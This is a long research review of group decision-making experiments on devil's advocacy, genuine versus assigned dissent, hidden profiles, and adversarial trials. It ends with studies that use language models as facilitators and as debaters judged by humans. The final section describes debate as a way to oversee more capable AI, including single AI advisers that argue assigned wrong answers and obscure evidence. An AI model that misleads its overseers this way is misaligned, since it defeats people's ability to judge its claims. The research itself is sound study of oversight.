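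*Group strategic decision making* describes an experiment in which groups worked online, with members contributing at different times. Groups using dialectical inquiry took significantly longer than consensus groups. They felt they had examined the problem in more depth, but their decisions were no better. Consensus groups were again more accepting of the decision and more willing to work together in future. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, a 2005 article by Fjermestad, reports almost identical findings, apparently from the same experiment, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

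Online discussion may remove the benefit of a devil's advocate while leaving the drawbacks. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk tested both methods in face-to-face and computer-based groups. They summarise earlier research more favourably than Schwenk's meta-analysis did, saying that both methods improve on expert approaches. Fjermestad concludes that there are still too few studies of groups using technology to generalise.

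The damage probably depends on how heated the disagreement becomes. De Dreu and Weingart accept that groups tend to decide better when members start with different preferences, but say this benefit disappears quickly as conflict intensifies. An advocate told to criticise might ask why the sales forecast is so high or why the sales director always gets it wrong, and the second question is more likely to inflame the disagreement.

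### Groups whose answers could be checked

In the business-case experiments, every group member usually received the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that any improvement might therefore have come from each person making better use of what they already knew after hearing the other side. An organisation also needs to know whether assigned opposition brings out facts that only one member holds, which hidden-profile experiments can test.

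Twenty-eight groups of three students made four decisions, such as which of three flats to rent. Half of the groups used a procedure related to dialectical inquiry. For three minutes, each member argued for one option and against the others, whatever they really thought. The members then swapped options twice, arguing for three minutes each time, so that everyone argued for every option. They finished with four minutes of free discussion. The other groups had 13 minutes of free discussion. Each correct decision earned every member a small bonus.

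In the first three decisions, option A was the best, but the way the researchers divided the facts made B look best to every member. (They also included some neutral facts, which the table leaves out.)

| Option | What each member saw | What the group knew altogether |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 merits, 3 faults | 9 merits, 3 faults |
| B | 6 merits, 2 faults | 6 merits, 6 faults |
| C | 4 merits, 3 faults | 6 merits, 3 faults |

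The procedure led groups to mention more of the facts their members knew. Groups with advocates mentioned 76% of the facts that everyone knew, compared with 69% in free discussion, and 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38%. The difference for facts that only one member knew grew with practice, from d = 0.16 in the first task to d = 1.15 in the fourth.

Their decisions did not improve. Across both conditions, groups chose the right option in only 7% of the hidden profiles, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In 81 cases, at least two of the three members favoured the same option before the discussion, and the group chose that option in 74 of them. No group chose the right option unless at least one member had favoured it beforehand.

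A rough calculation shows why a few more facts made so little difference. Let m be the share of single-member facts that come up in discussion, and suppose that everyone remembers them and counts all merits and faults equally. After the discussion, a member knows 3 + 6m merits of option A and its 3 faults, so merits exceed faults by 6m. For option B, the member knows 6 merits and 2 + 4m faults, so merits exceed faults by 4 − 4m. The two options are level when:

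6m = 4 − 4m, so m = 0.4

The average was 38% in free discussion, just below this point, and 44% with advocates, just above it. These averages include the fourth, easier task, so the comparison is only approximate. But it suggests that the procedure at best made A look slightly better than B to people who had all started out preferring B, and only if they gave the new facts as much weight as the ones they already had.

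In the fourth task, the facts each member saw already pointed to the right option. Greitemeyer and colleagues included it to check whether advocates would talk groups out of a good decision, and found no reliable sign that they did. Groups were right 89% of the time. The experiment was too small to be sure about either result, since with 14 groups in each condition it had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on decisions.

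A devil's advocate improved group decisions in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon. Roberto described the method in an earlier article, *Devil's Advocates* (2012). Groups tried to solve a murder mystery, devised by Stasser, in which members held different clues. In some groups, one member was assigned to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently.

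The type of problem may explain part of the difference. An alibi clearly rules out a suspect, whereas another merit of a flat has to be weighed against the others. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups shared facts better when they thought the problem had a definite solution. The advocates' roles also differed. A devil's advocate can attack whatever the group favours, while the students who took turns arguing for each option spent much of their time presenting cases that nobody was specifically challenging. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that members' own facts point more firmly to the wrong answer.

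It is unclear why the murder-mystery advocates helped, because the researchers did not observe them at work. Roberto says his other research suggests that advocates do better when they get people to explore new options than when they only find faults. If so, asking "what else do we know?" might achieve much of the effect. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking and constructive conflict, though these teams presumably need it least.

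### Software as the advocate

Human devil's advocates have to argue against colleagues they will see the next day, often for a position they don't hold. Software doesn't face that social pressure, and since large language models (programs trained on text to produce fluent writing) can follow a conversation, researchers have begun using them as devil's advocates in online groups. In an early study, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added one to groups that were making predictions about risk. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), the AI advocate led groups to examine the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

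*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied groups in which one person had less power than the rest. It put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would supposedly decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group chose whom to promote and which contractor to hire, and the instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the ambitious one. In one of the two decisions, a GPT-4o model posted a polite question or counterargument after about every eight messages. Seniors and juniors were both more satisfied with the process and the decision when the model took part. Juniors did not feel reliably safer about speaking up.

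Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a version in which the junior could also send objections privately to the software, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature, so they could not tell whether a message came from the junior. The table shows how juniors rated the experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

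| Juniors' average rating | No software | Software's own objections | Software that also relayed the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in speaking up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Having the software relay the junior's objections backfired. Several juniors had expected their opinions to carry more weight when the software expressed them, but saw the seniors ignore those opinions. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The software's own objections were more welcome, perhaps because juniors no longer felt they were the only ones disagreeing and had nothing personal at stake when the seniors dismissed the software's objections.

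Each of the two software conditions had only 12 juniors. The 2026 results for the software's own objections also match those from 2025. For example, the juniors' average for safety was 4.08 in both, with the same standard deviation. The 12 groups are therefore probably the same, which would mean the later paper is not an independent replication. Neither task had a correct answer, and the groups' final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. A devil's advocate that makes people happier with the process without changing who gets their way could make a one-sided decision look more legitimate.

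Two larger experiments used tasks with correct answers. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) randomly assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups to choose the best city for a sporting event from a hidden profile. Some groups had no help, some received one message asking them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as a facilitator. GPT-4o got groups to share more information, mainly by getting the least active members to take part. But neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final decision, much the same pattern as in Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment.

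Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, did find better decisions. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Members shared some facts, and each also held two private facts about every candidate. A GPT-5 model had access to these facts only if someone mentioned them. After new messages, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it posted that kind of message. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without objections.

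Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With the software, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did when it addressed the whole group, and the same number did when it wrote to each member privately. The odds of a correct choice were 2.69 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). If the true success rate without help is 32.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 36% to 75% with the software, so the improvement could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

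The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy. Nearly everybody received a summary, most also received a devil's advocate message, and many received a prompt to speak up. A summary alone could help people who had lost track of which candidate had which strengths.

The result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the software had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 55% of groups without the software are unanimous and that 60% of those are right. Then 33% of all groups score as correct and 22% are unanimously wrong. If the software raises unanimity to 84% without making anyone better at picking candidates, 50% of groups score as correct, but the share that are unanimously wrong also rises, to 34%. A large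 part of the measured gain could therefore come from greater agreement.

The discussions also offer some evidence of better judgement. Groups that shared one facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without help. Groups whose members received private messages mentioned 1.9, which was not reliably more than 1.7, yet they chose correctly just as often as groups that shared a facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped members turn limited knowledge into a unanimous vote. That would be useful in a group that has found the right answer, but it is an odd result for a procedure that includes a devil's advocate, who is meant to stop people agreeing too soon.

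The task was also easier than a typical hidden profile. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three should have favoured the right one and the group should have disagreed from the start. In Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment, all three members usually began with the same wrong preference. Alsobay's groups also had a different task and an older model, so comparing the two large experiments does not establish that devil's advocacy made the difference. To test this, researchers could give some groups only the summaries and prompts, give others the devil's advocate messages as well, and count both unanimous mistakes and correct choices.

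## Experiments comparing assigned with genuine dissent

A group knows that its devil's advocate was asked to object. In an ordinary meeting it is hard to tell how much that knowledge matters, because an advocate and a genuine dissenter would also say different things. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth had doubted the method for years, and in 1998 she and three Berkeley graduate students began an experiment to test whether the same objection works as well when the speaker has been assigned to make it.

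Nemeth thinks dissent is valuable mainly because of how it affects listeners' thinking, even when the dissenter is wrong. Dissenters rarely win, and in an interview with Ilaria Schlitz for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she said that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. But she argues that hearing one person disagree frees the others to consider more possibilities. Her experiments therefore measured what people thought and proposed, not whether their decisions were right.

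### The same words from a dissenter and from an advocate

Nemeth describes both of her experiments in Spirituality & Health. In the earlier one, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They discussed a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to a top band of more than $525,000. In a pretest, people who read the case favored low awards, and all the participants started below $150,000.

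Each participant received preprogrammed messages from the other three members of her group. On the first ballot, she learned that two of them agreed with her. In some groups, the third agreed as well. In others, the third argued for a high award as a sincere opinion. In the rest, the third argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in the last two conditions, so any difference in results had to come from what participants believed about the speaker.

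Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted these by origin and by the side they favoured. People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced the advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position than the sincere dissenter's group did. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*, sincere dissent also changed people's opinions more.

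Nemeth concluded that a devil's advocate appears to have the opposite of the intended effect, because his listeners convince themselves that they were right all along. Showing this would require comparing his listeners with people who heard no dissent. For the number of thoughts people had in favour of their own view, Nemeth's account compares them only with people who heard a sincere dissenter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people list four such thoughts after hearing either an advocate or no dissent, and two after hearing a sincere dissenter. The advocate's listeners would then have twice as many supporting thoughts as the sincere dissenter's listeners, although the advocate had changed nothing.

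The case also had no correct award. If the low figure was fair, the people the sincere dissenter persuaded moved away from the right answer.

### An advocate who believes what she argues

The obvious explanation for the result is that an advocate's objection says nothing about what she really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by varying what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Four people discussed a management problem on their computers for eight rounds. One of them was the researchers' accomplice, who typed the same scripted objections in every condition:

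| Condition | What the group knew about the dissenter |
|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | She held the view, and nobody had asked her to argue for it |
| Advocate, opinion unknown | The experimenter had asked her to argue for the view |
| Advocate who disagreed with her role | The experimenter had asked her to argue for the view, but she agreed with the majority |
| Advocate who agreed with her role | The experimenter had asked her to argue for the view, and she already held it |

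Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted them and rated their quality. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and those solutions were also more creative, as measured by a combination of quality and quantity. The kind of advocate the group had made no difference on any measure, although almost everyone had expected the advocate's own opinion to matter.

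The sincere dissenter and the advocate who agreed with the position she was assigned both believed the objection, the group knew that they did, and they used the same words. If listeners treated an objection only as evidence of what a colleague believes, the two should have had the same effect. They did not, and assigning the role seems to have removed the benefit of the dissent.

Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part. They can't change a role-player's mind, since the position comes with the role, so they have less reason to work out an answer. A role-player also doesn't show the courage of someone who disagrees without being asked. This explanation fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason best when they are really trying to persuade each other. But the experiment did not test it against other explanations. Participants who knew the experimenter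 had appointed the critic may have concluded that the objections were part of the procedure and didn't need an answer. That could be less of a problem in a company whose chief executive appoints the critic and expects the team to respond.

Nemeth's account and the abstract both give the direction of the results but not the number of participants or the size of the differences. This makes it hard to assess the finding that the three kinds of advocate did not differ, because a small experiment would also miss a moderate difference. No direct replication of either experiment appears to have been published.

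A computer program or an accomplice supplied the supposedly sincere dissenters' lines, so the experiments show what happens when listeners believe that someone means an objection. They do not measure any effect of sincerity on the speaker, because the script made every advocate argue as well as a true believer. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites research in which people who had to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for points they did not believe and sometimes gave superficial counterarguments. Business Standard's *Book Extract* adds that an advocate has little to gain by pressing hard and can let the majority refute her. In a real meeting, an advocate may therefore compare less favourably with a sincere dissenter than she did in Nemeth's experiments.

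Listeners' beliefs about the source also mattered in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Some seniors ignored a junior's genuine objections because software presented them as its own.

### Looking for evidence against the group's own choice

In Nemeth's experiments, participants read messages on a screen. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Dieter Frey and their colleagues instead studied people who talked face to face and really disagreed. Their early work measured how groups look for information. A group makes a provisional decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. The researchers then offer it further articles by experts, each with a one-sentence summary showing whether the article supports or contradicts the decision, and the group chooses which ones to read. A group that mostly picks supporting articles is showing confirmation bias.

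Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues reported three experiments in 2000 on how groups choose articles to read. The more members had favoured the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred articles supporting its choice, and a repeat with managers had the same result. Like-minded groups were also more one-sided than their members' separate choices of articles would predict, so talking to people who agreed made the bias worse. Groups with mixed opinions were less one-sided than predicted.

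In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), real disagreement did better than an appointed critic on the same kind of measure. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences and used the answers to form groups of three. In some groups all three members agreed, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy.

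*Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001), which summarises this line of research, reports that devil's advocacy still reduced the bias, though by less than real disagreement did. This conflicts with Nemeth's suggestion that an advocate makes people more one-sided, but the two measures are different. Someone may privately rehearse the case for her own view and still agree to read an article against it. The 201 people made only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations, so the experiment can't give a precise estimate of how much better real disagreement is.

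Disagreement seems to work partly by making groups less confident, which the researchers identified as an important link to a more balanced search. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) examined this link more closely in like-minded groups. The experimenters told some groups that they would have to justify their decision in an essay, and others that they would have to refute opposing arguments in a written debate, which gave them a practical reason to read opposing articles.

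In the experiment, 44 groups of trainee sergeants discussed whether Germany should have a professional army, and 41 groups of students aged 16 to 18 discussed whether to shorten college by a year. Groups could pick from five articles on each side. The sergeants asked for an average of 2.34 supporting articles and 0.86 opposing ones, and it made no difference whether they had to justify their decision or refute arguments. Students asked for about 1.5 more supporting articles than opposing ones if they had to justify their decision, but roughly equal numbers of each if they had to refute arguments.

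In a further experiment, the difference depended on confidence. Moderately confident groups adapted their reading to the task, but highly confident groups looked for supporting information whatever they had to do next. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on a group's willingness to hear objections, because the groups that most need an advocate may be the least likely to look into her objections. A colleague who really disagrees probably lowers the group's confidence in a way an advocate can't, because her opinion is itself a reason to think the others may be wrong.

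### Disagreement when nobody is right

Reading both sides doesn't guarantee a good decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) used a hidden profile task to test whether disagreement leads to better decisions.

They also wanted to separate two possible benefits of disagreement. A group whose members disagree is more likely to include somebody who is right, and that person may win the others over. Disagreement might also help when everybody is wrong. Brodbeck and colleagues could not separate these benefits in an experiment published in 2002. None of their like-minded groups found the best option, compared with 5% of groups in which one member disagreed with the other two and 50% of groups in which all three disagreed. But there were only three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them had to prefer the best one.

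Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates, each described by ten facts. The best candidate had seven merits and three faults, and each of the others had four merits and six faults. Of 71 people who saw all the facts in a pretest, 87% chose the best candidate. The researchers divided the facts so that each group member knew of three merits and three faults for the best candidate, and four merits and two faults for each of the others. Only 11% of the people who saw one of these partial sets chose the best candidate.

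Participants studied their fact sheets for 25 minutes, stated a preference and handed the sheets back. The researchers then formed groups based on these preferences. They told the groups that members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and required a unanimous decision. Groups had no time limit, but an experimenter asked those still talking after 45 minutes to decide. The researchers discarded 14 groups because of problems with the video recordings, which left 135.

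| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts from the start | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The most surprising result is that 12 groups chose the right candidate even though every member had initially preferred a wrong one. Majority rule and most other models of how groups combine opinions predict that a group will choose an option that at least one member already prefers. The result is some evidence, measured by whether groups chose correctly, for Nemeth's claim that dissent helps even when the dissenter is mistaken.

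However, the evidence is not strong. The difference between 7% and 26% is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.044). If three like-minded groups had found the best candidate instead of two, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The difference between 26% and 62% is much more reliable (p = 0.001), but the groups were not randomly assigned a member who favoured the best candidate. People who preferred that candidate on the basis of misleading facts may have weighed the facts more carefully than others, or given more weight to his particular merits. Either could have helped their groups apart from any effect of their dissent.

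How widely the group disagreed made no difference. Groups with one dissenter were right 44% of the time, and groups with three different preferences 43%. These figures combine groups with and without a supporter of the best candidate. This differs from Brodbeck and colleagues' result, perhaps because their task required groups to pool more of the facts before the best option became clear.

The experiment compared real disagreement with agreement and did not include a devil's advocate, so it can't show that an advocate would have done worse. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, in which students who took turns as advocates shared more facts but didn't make better decisions.

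### How disagreement changed the discussion

The main difference was in how long the groups talked. Groups with disagreement took 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 15.2 for like-minded groups. They also mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%, and repeated each fact more than twice as often. One like-minded group mentioned no facts, because its members said whom they preferred, found that they agreed and ended the discussion.

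Groups with disagreement also had less one-sided discussions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues scored each discussion from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the group treated all facts equally and higher scores mean that it favoured facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preference. Like-minded groups averaged 0.63 and groups with disagreement 0.55. Nearly all of the improvement was in which facts people repeated. Disagreement had little effect on which facts they first brought up, probably because nobody can tell that a fact is new to the others until someone mentions it.

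Longer and more balanced discussions gave the best candidate, who was otherwise neglected, a chance of being chosen. Like-minded groups mentioned 46% of the facts about him, and four of these groups never mentioned him. Groups that disagreed but in which nobody supported him mentioned 58%, and groups with a supporter mentioned 77%. After the researchers controlled for how much a group had discussed the best candidate, disagreement among its members no longer helped predict whether it would choose him.

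That analysis suggests how disagreement might lead to better decisions, but it relies on correlations. A group that has begun to notice the best candidate's strengths will naturally talk about him more, so getting closer to the answer may have caused some of the extra discussion. The length and thoroughness of the discussion predicted decision quality better than its balance did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues nevertheless think both are necessary, because groups in other hidden-profile experiments discussed more without deciding better.

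Simple arithmetic also suggests that hearing the facts was not enough. Let m be the share of the other members' private facts that come up, and suppose that everyone remembers them and counts all merits and faults equally. A member then knows 3 + 4m merits and 3 faults of the best candidate, so merits exceed faults by 4m. For each rival, she knows 4 merits and 2 + 4m faults, a difference of 2 − 4m. The candidates are level when:

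4m = 2 − 4m, so m = 0.25

Across all the groups with a hidden profile, 55% of the facts known to only one member came up. That was more than twice the share this calculation requires, but only 35% of the groups chose the best candidate. People evidently did not give the new facts full weight. Other research that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite suggests two reasons. People trust a fact less when nobody else can confirm it, and they examine a fact more critically when it counts against their own preference. A colleague who disagrees may help because she keeps returning to the fact after it first comes up.

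This may be why the students who took turns as advocates did no better. Greitemeyer and colleagues limited discussion to 13 minutes, about half the time that groups with real disagreement took in the pilot task. The advocates also swapped options every three minutes, so they had no reason to keep pressing a point. By the same calculation, their task also required groups to share about 40% of the private facts rather than 25%. Sincerity therefore may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. An advocate who had more time and kept a single role might have done better, as one did in Waddell, Roberto and Yoon's murder mystery.

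### Disagreement over a failing investment

Discussion can also strengthen escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested whether dissent could reduce it. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these decisions to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and one member played devil's advocate in some groups of each type. Each group then made a series of decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both disagreeing members and a devil's advocate.

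This suggests that an assigned role and real disagreement can work together. A member who doubts an investment may find it easier to say so if criticism is already part of the meeting, and an advocate may argue better when a colleague agrees with her. The result fits poorly with Nemeth's management experiment, in which assigning the role removed the benefit of dissent even when the advocate believed her own arguments. But making a series of decisions about money is very different from suggesting solutions, and Nemeth's advocate was the only dissenter in the group, whereas in the escalation experiment the advocate and the dissenter could be different people.

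Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups were rational to reduce their investment. A project that has lost money may still be the better choice from this point on, so withdrawing sooner avoids an error only if it is the right decision.

### Whether to appoint an advocate anyway

Nemeth's objection is strongest when an organisation can choose between a real dissenter and an appointed one. If someone in the group already doubts the plan, the evidence favours getting that person to speak over asking a colleague to imitate her. Many organisations do not have this choice. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that an organisation can ensure real disagreement only if it can still choose the group's members and knows their opinions beforehand. A management board has fixed members and makes many decisions, and its members may think alike because the company hired and promoted similar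 people.

For a board that already agrees, the relevant comparison is between a devil's advocate and no opposition at all, and the evidence mildly favours the advocate. Schwenk's meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy beats an unchallenged recommendation, and the work with employees and managers found that it reduces one-sided searching. The evidence against it is Nemeth's finding on supporting thoughts, which may show only that the advocate failed to help. However, a manager who has appointed a critic may become less interested in what the rest of the team thinks.

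Sincere dissent also has drawbacks. Groups whose members disagreed took about 70% longer to choose a pilot, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that real disagreement is likely to cause conflict and weaken cohesion in groups that work together permanently. Nemeth accepts that people dislike dissenters, and thinks this is why they hope to get the benefits of dissent from role-play instead. Disagreement is also useless if dissenters keep quiet. A lone dissenter is under more pressure to conform, which is one reason Schulz-Hardt and colleagues prefer groups with three different opinions, although groups with a lone dissenter did equally well in their experiment.

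Organisations could also encourage sincere disagreement without telling anyone what to argue. Business Standard's extract recommends giving people roles as experts on different subjects, so that each speaks from real knowledge. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research in which groups with a norm of critical discussion solved hidden profiles more often, and suggest that leaders draw out members' views before stating their own. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* recommends ground rules that make disagreement acceptable, and states that natural dissent produces better results than contrived dissent. That is a fair reading of the research, but most of that research comes from Nemeth's laboratory and the researchers around Schulz-Hardt and Frey. Independent teams have not yet tested the main findings against each other.

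Nemeth herself approves of one form of assigned opposition. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a memo against every purchase after the team has decided to make it. The memo's author spends several days writing pages of objections and then answers questions about them. Nemeth calls this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a real dissenter. The author is still playing a part, but has to do enough work to find objections that may prove convincing. If that is why the memo helps, effort may make up for some of the missing sincerity. This remains a hypothesis, because Nemeth's evidence for the memo is the firm's own practice.

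## Experiments in which two sides argue before a judge

In most of the experiments so far, the people who heard the objections also made the decision, and they often had a view of their own to protect. Courts in the English and American tradition instead have two advocates argue opposite cases before a judge or jury with no stake in either. Psychologists tested this arrangement with mock trials in the 1970s. AI researchers have since revived it to study whether people can judge the claims of software that has more information than they do.

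### Two lawyers and an expectation of guilt

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing advocates weaken an expectation that the judge already holds. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes the experiment in detail and criticizes it severely.

Students acted as judges in a case about a tavern brawl and had to decide whether the defendant's use of force against an assault was lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, half favourable to the defendant and half damaging. They led half of the students to expect that he was guilty. Some students heard all 50 statements from one person. Others heard the damaging ones from a "prosecutor" and the favourable ones from a "defence lawyer", who sat at separate tables.

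Students with no prior expectation reached similar verdicts whether they heard one speaker or two. Those who expected guilt convicted more often after hearing one. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements. Everyone got the same facts, so dividing them between two speakers made the difference. One plausible reason is that a speaker labelled "prosecution" reminds listeners that another side is coming.

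Damaska accepted the result but doubted that it had much to do with finding the truth. The case had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. A procedure that makes judges slower to convict will free more innocent people, but also more guilty ones. The facts were also exactly balanced, which is unusual, and in such a case a small influence may be enough to change the verdict.

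Damaska also objected that the single speaker did not represent the alternative system. In continental European courts, the judge questions the witnesses and has to read the file first, and may then be more receptive to answers that fit a theory formed from it. The adversary system lets judges suspend judgement for longer, but it has drawbacks. Lawyers prepare their witnesses and so may distort their memories, both sides may leave out a fact that helps neither, and a passive judge can't easily ask the question that would settle the matter. The students only listened, whichever version they heard. Damaska thought the experiment showed that in a close case, two opposed summaries of agreed facts counter an expectation of guilt better than one neutral summary.

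### When the facts favour one side

The same researchers then studied the advocates. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students investigated a similar brawl. They bought facts with points, at a rising price, and chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, who represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

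A common argument for the adversary system, that partisans search harder for evidence, held only when they had a weak case. When a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought about 26 facts on average and neutral advocates about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, there was no reliable difference. The table shows how this changed the evidence that reached the judge.

| Share of discovered facts favouring side A | Share presented by two neutral advocates | Share presented by two partisans | Share presented when only A's advocate was partisan |
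|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 88% |

Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was. The arithmetic of the search explains almost all of this. Partisans with the weaker case, facing another partisan, bought 27.5 facts on average, of which a quarter (6.9) helped them. Partisans with the stronger case bought only 17, of which three-quarters (12.8) helped. If each side passed on only what helped it, the weaker side's share would be:

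6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) ≈ 35%

The observed share was 36%. If both had bought the same number of facts, the share would have stayed at 25%.

Lind and colleagues pointed out that this can be a safeguard. The extra effort on the weaker side makes the record more accurate if the first facts found happen to be unrepresentative, but if they are representative, it makes the contest look closer to the judge than it is. A company that hires an able advocate for a hopeless alternative creates the same false impression.

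A partisan facing a neutral advocate moved the record roughly 8 to 13 points in the partisan's favour, whatever the facts. A committee that hears a determined critic and an impartial analyst may therefore get evidence that leans towards the critic. Each condition had only five to ten pairs, which the researchers assembled afterwards from people who had mostly worked separately. Nobody gave a verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the skewed evidence would have changed decisions.

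Advocates may also come to believe their own case. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on American legal procedure, playing an adversarial role shifts lawyers' interpretation of the evidence, beliefs and judgements towards the side they represent. This is a reason to leave the decision to someone who has not argued either side.

### AI debaters with human judges

Damaska proposed filming a staged accident and having lawyers question people who had watched the film, so that researchers could check the judges' findings against the facts. Recent experiments with AI debaters also use questions with known answers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves by having two of them argue for opposite answers. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Experiments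 usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time.

Early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. When Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes with one adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up. Khan and colleagues (2024) also gave debaters a text hidden from the judge, and human judges got up to 88%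 of questions right. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker AI models as judges, found that debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when the debaters had no extra information.

People rarely come to a real dispute without a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and judged the claim again. The AI systems could cite relevant scientific sources.

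Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was clear among people with mainstream beliefs (15 points) but small and statistically unreliable among sceptics (5 points). Judges also had a better Brier score after debate (0.231) than after hearing one adviser (0.335). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges who heard one adviser would have done better to express no opinion. The main comparisons count the 896 sessions rather than the 68 people who produced them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

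Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which few people have firm opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. In one pair of statements, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants picked a statement, rated their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy, which argued for one statement. The full study used 507 people in five versions of the procedure, and the table shows the two main ones.

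| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
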